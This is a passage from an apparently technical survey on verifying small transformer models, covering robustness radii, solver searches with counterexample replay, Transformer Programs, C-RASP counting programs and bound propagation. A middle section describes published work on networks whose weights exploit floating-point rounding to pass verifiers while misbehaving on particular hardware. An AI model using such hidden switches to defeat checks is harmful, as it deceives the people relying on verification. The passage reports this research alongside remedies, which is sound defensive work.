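Suppose every coordinate of r may change by up to ε. To reduce the margin as much as possible, one moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction that hurts y. The loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of u_y − uₜ, which is written ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁. The decision is therefore safe as long as ε is less than the certified radius

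ρ = m / ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁

and if there are several competitors, the smallest of these values counts.

Suppose the final vector is r = (0.3, 0.1), and the weights are (0.5, −1) for the single quotation mark and (−0.5, 0.5) for the double one, with no constants b. The scores are 0.05 and −0.10, so the model outputs the single mark with a margin of 0.15. The difference of the weights is (1, −1.5), whose absolute values add up to 2.5, so the radius is 0.15/2.5 = 0.06. The worst change of this size gives (0.24, 0.16), where both scores are −0.04 and the two marks tie. For ε = 0.05, the margin is at least 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025, so the decision cannot change.

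Over the 1,280 prompts, the radii ranged from 0.0151 to 0.0364 with a median of 0.0226, so all exceeded the required 0.01. The radii describe changes to an internal vector. Replacing one word in the prompt may move that vector much further, and the radii give no information about such changes.

### Exact numbers and the numbers on the chip

Somani's proofs apply to arithmetic with exact fractions, but the model runs in floating-point arithmetic. The verified circuit's scores in PyTorch differed from the exact ones by at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. If each of the two scores is off by at most δ, the decision can change only where the margin is at most 2δ. When the domain is a list of prompts, running every prompt on the hardware also settles the decisions for that hardware, as long as it always adds in the same order. Robustness can't be checked this way because there are too many changed vectors to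 try.

For larger models, the order of addition is often not fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the output of language models in 12 settings that varied in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Even with greedy decoding, the text could differ between settings because rounding changed which token scored highest. With 32-bit numbers, the variation nearly disappeared. The greedy version of the key-value property could therefore hold on one machine and fail on another if two scores are close enough.

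Someone who controls the weights can make a network's output on a real machine differ greatly from its output in exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. A network can use such a sum, or one whose result depends on the order of addition, as a switch that makes it behave correctly in exact arithmetic and wrongly on a particular type of machine. Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind, and all the verifiers they tested approved them. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the machine computes a different function from the one verified.

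Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. The certifier he examined uses a test similar to the one for the certified radius. It multiplies ε by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change anywhere in the network, and certifies an image if the margin is larger than the result. The certifier's calculations are exact and formally verified. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search found none at the sizes of change people normally use.

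Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause rounding errors that can exceed the small true signal. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found a permitted change that altered the classification. The same manipulation of a network for colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

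Murray's remedy is to calculate the largest possible rounding error across all inputs in the region and require the margin to exceed that as well. His certifier rejects all the false certificates he found and takes milliseconds per image, but it covers only feed-forward networks with simple activation functions. Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that a few studies specify the implementation down to the order of operations, usually in C, because standard file formats for networks omit these details.

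A third option, for an engineer who can choose the arithmetic, is to use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. Szász and colleagues mention them as a way to keep rounding errors within known limits. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order unless they overflow, and an SMT solver can represent the numbers exactly as strings of bits. The constraints then describe the rounded computation itself, but the solver must handle every bit of every number.

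## Running the search, replaying the counterexample and repairing the model

The solver returns a candidate counterexample, which the engineer checks by running the real model on it. This step is called replay. For the message filter, the counterexample is real if the filter accepts the message even though it breaks the key-value rule.

The engineer chooses the input alphabet and length, uses a solver to search for a counterexample, and replays any it finds on the model. If the model violates the property, the engineer looks for the cause, changes the training data or the model, retrains, and searches the whole domain again. Rechecking only the old counterexample is not enough, because retraining changes all the weights and can make the model fail on other inputs.

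### What to conclude from each answer

| Result of the search | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Sat", and replay confirms the violation | The property is false for this model | Look for the cause |
| "Sat", but the model handles the input correctly | The constraints do not match the model | Correct the encoding, or exclude this input and search again |
| "Unsat" | No violation at this length, if the constraints match the model | Check the encoding, then try the next length |
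| "Unknown" or a timeout | None | Simplify the problem or use another method |

Lee and colleagues follow this procedure with the SMT solver Z3, using a separate query for each input length. If replay shows that a witness is spurious, they exclude that input and search again, up to twenty times. If all twenty attempts fail, they treat the result as inconclusive. Excluding these inputs does not weaken a later "unsat", because replay has already shown that the program runs correctly on each of them.

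A timeout is no evidence that a property holds. In one bracket-matching experiment, the solver timed out on a model for which ordinary testing had already found a failure. In another experiment, the solver ran for eight hours without an answer, and running the program on every input then found no failure.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, also replay counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. They ignored the expected outputs that some tools submitted, because these were sometimes missing or different from the network's real output. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong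 answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16.

### Models that convert to Python code

Lee and colleagues study Transformer Programs, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs*. These are transformers restricted so that they can be converted into equivalent Python code after training.

In a Transformer Program, the vector at each position consists of separate named variables. A variable may be categorical, such as the token at that position, or numerical, such as a count. Each component reads a few variables and writes its result to a new one, so it never overwrites earlier results. The components are of three kinds:

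- A categorical attention head has a learned matching rule, such as "the previous position". It picks one matching position and copies a variable from there.
- A numerical attention head adds up a number over all matching positions, which lets it count.
- A feed-forward layer is a lookup table that turns a few variables into a new category.

At the end, a classifier scores each possible label by adding up learned weights for the variables, and the program outputs the label with the highest score.

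Gradient descent cannot train discrete choices directly, so during training a head can read a weighted mixture of several variables instead of just one. A setting called the temperature controls how even the mixture is. Lee and colleagues lower it from 3.0 to 0.01, which makes one option dominate, and then keep only the option with the largest weight.

These restrictions remove the exponentials and the products of unknowns that make ordinary attention hard to encode, but they also make the models less capable. Friedman and colleagues found that ordinary transformers did better on most of their algorithmic tasks, and by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

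### Seven copies of the same symbol

In the histogram task, the program must replace each symbol with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so the correct answer for 1, 5, 1, 2 is 2, 1, 2, 1. Lee and colleagues trained programs on sequences of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. One of these programs was right on every sequence in its sampled test set, but verification found that for seven copies of the symbol 4, it output six at every position instead of seven.

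The extracted code shows why the program fails. An attention head finds all the 4s and correctly counts seven, but the program takes its possible answers from the column names of the classifier's weight file, which run only from 1 to 6. No training example had the answer seven, so the classifier never got that label. The program must therefore fail on all six sequences that repeat one symbol seven times.

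Such an omission can easily happen by chance. The number of possible inputs is

6¹ + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ + 6⁶ + 6⁷ = 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 + 46,656 + 279,936 = 335,922.

A uniform random sample of 20,000 of these would contain none of the six sequences about 70% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then ran another model of the same size, trained from a different random starting point, on all 335,922 inputs. It failed on 42 of them, which were the six sequences with seven equal symbols and 36 of the 216 sequences in which some symbol occurs exactly six times. This model did have the label six, so a missing label cannot explain those 36 failures. Large counts had been rare in its training data.

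To repair the model, they changed the training data so that 45% of the examples were built to contain large counts. Most of those examples repeated a single symbol throughout. They then retrained the whole model from five random starting points, and all five new models were right on all 335,922 inputs.

Adding a label "7" to the old classifier would probably not have been enough, because the label also needs suitable weights. In one of the retrained models, a component counts the 4s and gets seven at each position, and another adds the seven counts to get 49. The table shows how these numbers affect the two highest label scores.

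| Contribution to the score | Label 6 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count alone favours the wrong label, but the sum of the counts corrects this. The original models also computed both numbers, so the retraining had to change how the model used them.

### Results on nine tasks

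Lee and colleagues tested nine tasks. In the table below, "token accuracy" is the share of output tokens that are correct, and "sequence accuracy" is the share of answers in which every token is correct. The first two columns of figures are for the best models from the original training runs, and the third is for the models they selected after trying to improve the training. Lengths exclude the beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence markers.

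| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy after changes (%) | Result of checking the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No failure on 335,922 inputs |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No failure on 19,530 inputs |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Reverses 3, 1, 3 as 3, 3, 3 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Fails on a sequence of 15 brackets |
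| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Fails on a sequence of 15 brackets |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | No failure up to seven symbols |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Fails on sequences of two to six symbols |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Outputs 31 for 19 + 22 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Outputs 107 for 9 + 99 |

The double histogram task is to count, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does. The hints in the last task are letters that mark the position of each digit. For some tasks, including frequency ranking, the final test set contained more difficult cases than the original one, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

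Token accuracy is a poor guide to whether a program solves a task. The original addition program got 75.12% of tokens right but only 2.73% of complete answers, so almost every answer contained an error. If errors occurred independently at this token accuracy, about 32% of four-token answers would be completely right. A program that got exactly one token wrong in every four-token answer would have a token accuracy of 75% and a sequence accuracy of zero. The score for addition also counts filler tokens after the answer, which can hide mistakes in the digits.

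The property being verified needs to cover the complete answer. In the bracket task, the program has to label every prefix of the sequence as balanced, incomplete or invalid. On one input with a mismatched closing bracket, the program correctly output "invalid" but then output "incomplete" at the next position, which is wrong because later brackets cannot repair a mismatch. A property that covers only the final label could miss this error.

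### Repairs that do not work

The sorting task shows why the whole domain needs checking after each repair. Given six 3s, the original program returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Lee and colleagues first added many examples with repeated values to the training data, as they had for the histogram. All five retrained models then sorted sequences of six equal values correctly, but the average number of failures over all 19,530 inputs rose from 11 to 48, probably because the repeated examples had displaced other inputs.

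They then kept a varied set of ordinary examples and added difficult ones. One of the five models passed on every input, but another failed on 68, and the average was 15 failures, still worse than before any repair. Increasing the share of difficult examples produced no perfect model. The successful model was one of about 30 they retrained in various ways, so there is no reliable recipe for sorting. The result for that model is still valid, however many attempts it took to find, because the check covered every input.

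Finding the cause of a failure does not always suggest a repair either. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the frequency-ranking program should output 4, 3, 1 but outputs 4, 4, 1. It correctly counts four 4s. Without this count, the scores at the second position of the answer would be 15.89 for label 3 and 15.80 for label 4. The count lowers the score for 3 by 8.58 but the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4 again.

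A larger model, trained with more ties and more data, output 4, 1, 1 for the same input. It also counted correctly, and a correct count was again the deciding factor in its choice of a wrong label. Each of the two programs has 96 learned components and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could explain these errors but could not recover either program's complete ranking method.

### When to try every input

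For small domains, running the program on every input is often better than using a solver. Enumeration needs no encoding, and it finds all the failures instead of one at a time. Lee and colleagues used it to find that the histogram model failed on exactly 42 inputs.

The solver's running times for double histogram are another reason to prefer enumeration. For sequences of six symbols, the solver took 5,923 seconds to prove that there was no failure. That is about 0.13 seconds for each of the 46,656 sequences, so enumeration would be faster if one run of the program takes less time than that. For seven symbols, the solver did not finish within eight hours, and Lee and colleagues ran the Python program on all 279,936 sequences instead.

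Several of the other domains are also small. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sequences of 15 brackets of one type, and 12,100 additions of numbers with one or two digits, if 7 and 07 count as different inputs. With two types of bracket, there are 4¹⁵ sequences, or about a billion. Checking them all takes much more computing but may still be possible with a fast implementation.

Random testing finds common failures quickly, but it needs about 24,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 42 histogram failures. For the same chance of finding one of the six failures that come from the missing label, it needs about 168,000, which is half of all possible inputs.

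### Solvers and gradients as search methods

A solver is more useful when the domain is too large to list or the inputs are real numbers. A solver can also help find counterexamples without proving anything. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) run a small image classifier and record each branch the code takes as a condition on the input. They reverse one of these conditions and use a solver to find an input that takes the other branch. They run the classifier on the new input and repeat the process until the classification changes or time runs out.

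The solver used by Hong and colleagues cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, so the constraints treat them as constants, using their values from the current run. Because the constraints are approximate, the researchers count a success only after confirming it on the original model. They allowed a change to only one of the 3,072 numbers in an image and gave each search 15 minutes. On three small transformers, the solver-guided search changed the classification for 140 of 300 model-image pairs, while a search that used only the model's outputs succeeded for 21. With two convolutional networks included, the success rates were 60% and 15%, respectively.

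On one of the transformers, random values for the selected number succeeded in only 1 to 5% of 100 tests. But 100 tests is few, and one could scan the range of a single number much more finely.

Exact solvers cannot handle larger language models, but gradients can guide a search for inputs that violate the property. The search treats each token as a vector and calculates how a small change to that vector would affect the score of an unwanted output. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible token replacement at every position. The search then tries a promising replacement, runs the model on the resulting token sequence, and repeats.

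Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used two such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They searched for inputs on which a particular token gets the highest score, for tokens where this happens on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. That many random inputs would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of including a one-in-a-billion case. Their goal was to estimate how rare these outputs are, but the methods work by finding examples, and both gave better estimates than random sampling with the same number of runs.

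Their simpler method scores each token separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. Their example is an output that appears only if the last two tokens are equal. The key-value rule also involves a pair of neighbouring tokens, so it may cause the same problem. Their other method changes one token at a time but scores the complete sequence after each change, which takes combinations into account.

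Gradients do not always help. *P(Yes)* (2026) compares ways to search for the answer that a model scores highest on a puzzle. The best search that tried only real answers did better than gradient ascent for all four combinations of model and problem set, without checking more answers. Gradient ascent also needed extra computation that is not included in the number of answers checked. But *P(Yes)* also mentions unpublished work in which using gradients raised accuracy from 75.1% to 94.5% with a model trained specifically to score answers.

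Gradients are of little direct use for an extracted Transformer Program. Its choices are discrete, so a small change to the input usually has no effect. One could calculate gradients for the soft version used in training, but would have to replay any input found that way on the final program.

It is sensible to start with random tests and then use a gradient search if the model allows it, since both take little computation compared with a proof. Enumeration is the best way to get a proof if the domain is small enough. Otherwise, a solver is worth trying.

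### How a proof can mislead

Replay exposes a faulty encoding only when the solver returns a witness. If the constraints wrongly exclude a real counterexample, the solver returns "unsat" and there is nothing to replay. Fixing all the input tokens in the constraints and comparing the output with the program's, for many inputs, can reveal such mistakes. Another test is to run the verifier on a model with known failures. If it reports "unsat" for the histogram model with 42 failures, the verifier must contain an error.

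VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks of this kind. In one, every network has a counterexample that the benchmark's designers tried to hide from standard gradient searches, so an "unsat" result very likely means the verifier has a bug. The other has networks built from 100 logical formulas, half of which are known to be satisfiable.

The property's encoding can also be incomplete. Lee and colleagues' solver checked frequency ranking without the rule about ties, so its counterexamples were real, but an "unsat" result would not have covered the whole task.

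The search domain can be too small to contain the failure. A search over histogram inputs up to six symbols long could never reveal the missing label seven, because no symbol can occur seven times in a sequence that short. The check of double histogram covered inputs up to seven symbols long, but that model's training data included sequences of eight, so 1,679,616 possible inputs of that length went unchecked. Jiang and colleagues avoid a length limit by verifying counting programs for inputs of every length.

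The engineer also has to verify the version of the model that will run. At one point in training, a soft addition model got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the Python program extracted from it got only 14.16%. Further training towards discrete choices did not preserve the soft model's performance, and the run ended at 56.12%. All five double-histogram models exceeded 99.89% in their soft form, but only one was still perfect at the end, and the worst fell to 32.01%.

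The histogram models that passed on all 335,922 inputs were tested as neural networks with discrete choices, before conversion to Python. The extracted code should behave identically, and running it on the same inputs would show whether the conversion changed any outputs.

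## Checking inputs of every length through a counting program

A search over messages of up to seven tokens cannot show whether a model breaks the key-value rule on a message of eight. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) remove the length limit by verifying a short program instead of a transformer. They write the program in C-RASP, a small language whose main operation is counting earlier tokens. They use an existing tool for control software to try to prove a claim about every input, however long.

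### How a C-RASP program works

A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which has either a truth value or a whole number as its value at every position of the input. A rule can test the current token, combine other rules with "and", "or" and "not", add, subtract or compare numbers, or count positions. The expression #φ is the number of positions, up to and including the current one, where φ is true. The program accepts a sequence if its last rule is true at the last position.

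The following program recognises balanced brackets, with l for an opening bracket and r for a closing one:

```
L   = #l
R   = #r
V   = L < R
CV  = #V
Out = (CV = 0) ∧ (L = R)
```

V is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened, and CV counts how often that has happened. On the input l r r l, the program computes:

| Position | Token | L | R | V | CV | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
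| 1 | l | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| 2 | r | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
| 3 | r | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| 4 | l | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

The two counts are equal at the end, but the program rejects the sequence because CV still records the mistake at position 3.

Attention can do this kind of counting by averaging, as in the undecidability proof based on equations. A head that weights all positions up to i equally computes the proportions L/i and R/i, and comparing these gives the same result as comparing L with R.

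### C-RASP and trained transformers

Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP in *Counting Like Transformers* and compiled its programs into softmax transformers. The translation also works in the other direction for idealised transformers that use a fixed number of bits outside attention and logarithmically many inside it. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues explain that these transformers recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs do.

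Training may not find a program even if a transformer can represent it. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) study an idealised training procedure. For each n, the procedure chooses a transformer with a window of n tokens that gives the right output on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. Among the transformers that meet this condition, it favours those with few layers and heads, low precision, small weights and little attention between distant positions. They prove that if a C-RASP program can compute the task, then from some n onwards every chosen transformer is right on all inputs that fit in its window. The proof does not show how large n has to be. It also assumes a perfect fit to every short input, whereas real training uses gradient descent on a sample.

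Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple languages, using sequences of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. One of these four requires only that the last token other than e be a b.

The C-RASP hypothesis goes further and claims that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a C-RASP program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample. No C-RASP program can decide in general whether the number of a's is even, but if there are at most 50 a's, a program can list the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on. Transformers still fail to generalise on this limited task. Zetzsche and colleagues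 think the size of the program explains the failure, because the list grows in proportion to the limit, whereas a test for "more than 50 a's" only has to store the number 50. They prove that an ideal learner can succeed with a number of examples exponential in the program's size. This upper bound is consistent with the failure but does not prove that the task needs that many examples.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes any language a finite automaton can recognise and decides whether a C-RASP program can recognise it too. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm's answer predicted length generalisation better than earlier classifications did.

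Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues note that even in experiments where generalisation succeeds, accuracy always falls at long enough lengths. A claim about inputs of every length is therefore much stronger than anything these experiments support for a trained model.

### Equations on streams

Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. A Lustre variable is an endless stream with one value per time step, and an equation defines each stream. Two operators handle time. pre(X) is the value of X at the previous step, and A -> B takes its first value from A and all later values from B. If the input I is 0 for an opening bracket, the rule L = #l becomes

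```
L = (0 -> pre(L)) + (if I = 0 then 1 else 0);
```

The total starts at 0 and goes up by one whenever an opening bracket arrives. The other rules translate almost word for word.

C-RASP programs take finite sequences as input, but Lustre streams are infinite. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an end marker after the last token and fill the rest of the stream with another symbol. At the marker, they check whether the program accepted at the previous step.

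The user states the claim as a "check", a condition that must be true at every step of every input stream. Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre, then uses SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 to look for a proof or a counterexample. If it finds a stream that violates the check, the researchers convert the stream back into a sequence of tokens.

### Proof by induction

A solver cannot try every length, but it can cover all of them by induction, using two finite checks. It checks whether the claim holds at the first step (the base case) and whether the claim holding at any one step implies that it holds at the next (the induction step).

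One claim to check is that the bracket program accepts only sequences of even length. P is the number of tokens so far. In the base case, one of L and R is 1 and the other is 0, so Out is false and the claim holds.

The induction step fails at first, because the solver may choose any values for the previous step that satisfy the claim. For example, L = 3, R = 2, CV = 0 and P = 4 satisfy it because Out is false. If the next token is r, the values become L = 3, R = 3 and P = 5, and the program accepts at an odd length. No real input produces the first set of values, since three opening and two closing brackets make five tokens, not four, but the claim alone does not exclude them.

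The remedy is to prove a second fact as well:

L + R = P

At the first step, both sides of P = L + R are 1. Every further token adds 1 to P and 1 to either L or R, so the equation still holds. Whenever the program accepts, L = R, so P = 2L, which is even. This proves the claim for every length, although the solver handled only one unknown token and a few unknown numbers.

One can also assume the original claim for several consecutive steps instead of one. This often helps, but not here, because the solver can start with L further ahead of R and still have the wrong value for P. The hard part of such a proof is finding the additional fact. Kind 2 looks for such facts automatically while it searches for counterexamples of increasing length.

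### The key-value rule as a counting program

To express the key-value rule, a program has to look at the previous token. Jiang and colleagues use a version of C-RASP that can count within a limited distance, so #(1,1) k counts the keys exactly one position back and is either 0 or 1. With the alphabet k, a, b and x from before, where k is the only key and a and b are the approved values, this program accepts exactly the sequences that break the rule:

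```
PrevKey = 1 ≤ #(1,1) k
Lapse   = PrevKey ∧ ¬(a ∨ b)
Lapses  = #Lapse
Bad     = k ∨ (1 ≤ Lapses)
```

The first three rules count the tokens that wrongly follow a key. The last rule also covers a message that ends on a key, since k is then true at the last position. The program closely resembles one by Huang and colleagues that tests whether a sequence contains ab.

Suppose a simple filter accepts any message with at least as many approved values as keys. The Lustre program below checks whether this filter obeys the rule. The numbers 0 to 3 stand for k, a, b and x.

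```
node KeyValue(I: int) returns (Bad: bool);
var Tokens, Key, Value, Lapse, Accept: bool;
    Lapses, Keys, Values: int;
let
  Tokens = (true -> pre(Tokens)) and (0 <= I) and (I <= 3);
  Key    = (I = 0);
  Value  = (I = 1) or (I = 2);
  Lapse  = (false -> pre(Key)) and not Value;
  Lapses = (0 -> pre(Lapses)) + (if Lapse then 1 else 0);
  Bad    = Key or (Lapses >= 1);

  Keys   = (0 -> pre(Keys)) + (if Key then 1 else 0);
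  Values = (0 -> pre(Values)) + (if Value then 1 else 0);
  Accept = (Keys <= Values);

  check not (Tokens and Accept and Bad);
tel
```

This version has no end marker. No rule depends on later inputs, so its value at any step is the same as if the message ended there. One check, applied at every step, therefore covers messages of every length. `Tokens` is true as long as all inputs so far have been valid.

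The filter fails the check. The message `a k` contains one key and one approved value, so the filter accepts it, but the message ends with a key. No shorter counterexample exists, because the filter rejects `k` on its own.

A better filter counts only the approved values that come directly after a key:

```
Answered = (0 -> pre(Answered))
           + (if (false -> pre(Key)) and Value then 1 else 0);
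Accept   = (Keys = Answered);
```

An induction proof for this filter again needs an additional fact:

Keys = Answered + Lapses + (1 if the current token is a key, otherwise 0)

At the first step, both sides are 1 if the token is a key and 0 if it is not. After that, the last term counts a key until the next token arrives, which moves the key to Answered or Lapses. A new key adds 1 to both sides. When the filter accepts, Keys = Answered, so the other two terms add up to 0. Neither can be negative, so both are 0, and the message contains no lapse and does not end on a key. The filter therefore satisfies the rule on messages of every length.

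### Learning programs from examples

Before the check, a person has to write the program or a computer has to find it. Jiang and colleagues use simulated annealing to search for programs that fit labelled examples. The user fixes the number of rules and the largest constant. At each step, the search randomly changes one rule and calculates a penalty of 1,000 points per misclassified example, 200 per unused rule and 100 per unit of program size. It keeps any change that does not increase the penalty. If the penalty rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 1 and gradually falls, apart from occasional small increases.

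With these settings, the search in practice moves only to programs at least as good as the current one. At the starting temperature, the probability of accepting a program even 100 points worse is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Jiang and colleagues combine the search with Kind 2 in two ways. In minimisation, they start from a known program and look for a smaller one that accepts the same sequences. In constrained learning, they look for a program that fits the examples and accepts only sequences that a given rule allows. Whenever Kind 2 finds a counterexample, they add it to the examples and search again. For a message filter, one could supply labelled messages and the key-value rule, and any program the search returned would obey the rule.

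They tested 18 languages, with 1,000 examples of up to 100 tokens for each and a limit of 300 seconds. The table shows some of the results. In the last two columns, the first number is the search time and the second is the verification time, both in seconds.

| Language | Accuracy from examples alone, training / test (%) | Minimisation | Constrained learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains ab | 100 / 100 | 2.2 + 12.5 | 145.0 + 10.4 |
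| Majority | 100 / 100 | 4.8 + 19.9 | 61.4 + 8.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 99.75 / 99.5 | 27.7 + 41.7 | Failed |
| Brackets, at most 2 deep | 99.75 / 100 | 63.9 + 90.8 | 68.5 + 48.2 |
| Brackets, at most 3 deep | 99.00 / 98.01 | Failed | Failed |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100 / 100 | 88.7 + 42.4 | Failed |

Minimisation succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages and constrained learning for 11. Seven of the constrained-learning runs needed only one round, and verification took 8 to 18 seconds in each. "Contains ab" is the benchmark most similar to the key-value rule, so a similar check on a small filter might also take only seconds.

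A failure in the table means the procedure found no fully accurate program within the time limit, so the results do not show how often Kind 2 itself was unable to settle a check. Testing can also miss errors. The program for brackets at most two deep got every test example right but two of the 800 training examples wrong.

A proof of equivalence does not show that the program used as the specification is correct. Jiang and colleagues describe their Majority language as sequences with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed in their appendix accepts sequences with at least as many b's as a's. If they used that program, Kind 2 would have proved it equivalent to a smaller version with the same mistake.

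### Checks that may never finish

No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts anything at all. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this by showing that comparisons between counts can enforce multiplication, which again leads to Hilbert's tenth problem. To represent 3 × 2 = 6, they use a sequence like

xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

where the capital letters are separate tokens. The program requires that, at every y, the lead of z over Z equals the number of x's, and that, at every Y, the numbers of z and Z are equal. Every block must then contain as many z's or Z's as there are x's, and the total number of z's is the product of the numbers of x's and y's. Counts of counts, such as the number of bracket violations above, are already enough for the proof.

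For some C-RASP programs, Kind 2 must therefore run forever or stop without an answer. This can happen when the claim is true but Kind 2 never finds the extra facts that an induction proof needs.

Some restricted programs avoid this problem. Zetzsche and colleagues show that deciding whether a program accepts any input is NP-complete if the program compares counts only with constants and never subtracts them. They translate such programs into automata whose counters switch between increasing and decreasing only a limited number of times. The translation also works for programs that may compare counts with each other but never count the results of other counts. The first filter above is in this second group. Combining the translated automaton with the three-state automaton for the key-value rule gives an algorithm that always decides whether the program obeys the rule. If the program breaks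 the rule, the shortest counterexample may be exponentially long, but there is always one with a short description, such as "a repeated a million times, then k".

### From the program back to the model

Jiang and colleagues call C-RASP programs interpretable surrogates for transformers, but their search learns a program from examples without using a transformer's weights. A proof about the program applies to a trained model only if the two are shown to agree. The same condition applies to the circuits that contain programs in place of attention heads.

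In their own experiments, the search took 1.57 seconds to find a program with perfect accuracy for sequences of a's with even length. A transformer trained on the same task for almost 18 minutes was right on only 69.4% of validation sequences of up to 50 tokens and 53.2% of those with 101 to 150. Huang and colleagues did get transformers to generalise on this task, so the poor accuracy may be due to the training setup. Whatever the cause, a proof about the program would not have revealed that this transformer fails.

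The transformer obeys the key-value rule if the program accepts every message the transformer accepts, and the program accepts only messages that obey the rule. The two don't have to agree on every message. But proving the first condition is itself a verification problem about the transformer, and in general it is no easier than the original one. On a finite domain, one could compare the program and the transformer on every input, but one could just as well check the rule on the transformer directly.

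Translating the transformer itself into a program would avoid this comparison. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate idealised transformers with fixed precision throughout, but the resulting program can be exponentially larger than the transformer. These transformers can count only up to some limit, so none of them agrees with the bracket program at every length. If a real model rounds in the same way, any agreement must end at some length or at the end of its context window. A model that writes intermediate tokens before it answers would need an extension of C-RASP, such as the one Jiang, Hahn and colleagues use in their proof about chains of thought. Jiang, Hague and colleagues leave verifying such programs to future work.

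Counterexamples are easier to transfer from the program to the transformer than proofs, because an engineer can run the transformer on one and see whether it makes the same mistake, even if the two disagree on other inputs. If the transformer rejects a message that the program wrongly accepted, the engineer can add that message to the examples for the next search. An engineer can also deploy the verified program instead of the transformer, so that the proof applies to the system that runs.

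## Proving that small changes to one input leave the output unchanged

Local robustness covers only one input and its changed versions, so verifiers can work on the trained transformer rather than a surrogate program, and on larger models than exact solvers can handle. For example, a verifier might check whether a message filter still accepts a particular message after someone replaces a few words in a free-text field.

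The margin is the score of the class the model originally chose minus the highest score of any other class. The model is robust if the margin is positive for every input in the perturbation region.

Researchers define the region in two main ways. One is to list the permitted words for each position. This gives a finite set, but it grows quickly. With five options at each of 20 positions, there are about 95 trillion versions of a sentence. The other way, used in most work on transformers, is to let a word's embedding (the vector that represents it) move by up to a distance ε in any direction, which gives a ball. Distance can mean the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates (the ℓ₁ norm), straight-line distance (ℓ₂) or the largest absolute change to any one coordinate (ℓ∞).

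### Carrying bounds through the layers

Finding the exact minimum of the margin is possible only for very small transformers, such as those in the mixed-integer encoding. Bound propagation instead finds limits that are easy to compute and certain to hold. It starts with the range of each input coordinate and works through the network, finding a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, the model is robust on the whole region.

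The simplest version stores only a range for each number. Suppose x is the change to one coordinate, between −1 and 1, and

margin = 1.2 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

The margin is never below 0.2. But each maximum ranges from 0 to 1, and subtracting both upper limits gives a lower bound of −0.8. This bound is too low because the calculation treats the two maxima as independent, when they cannot both be 1 at the same x.

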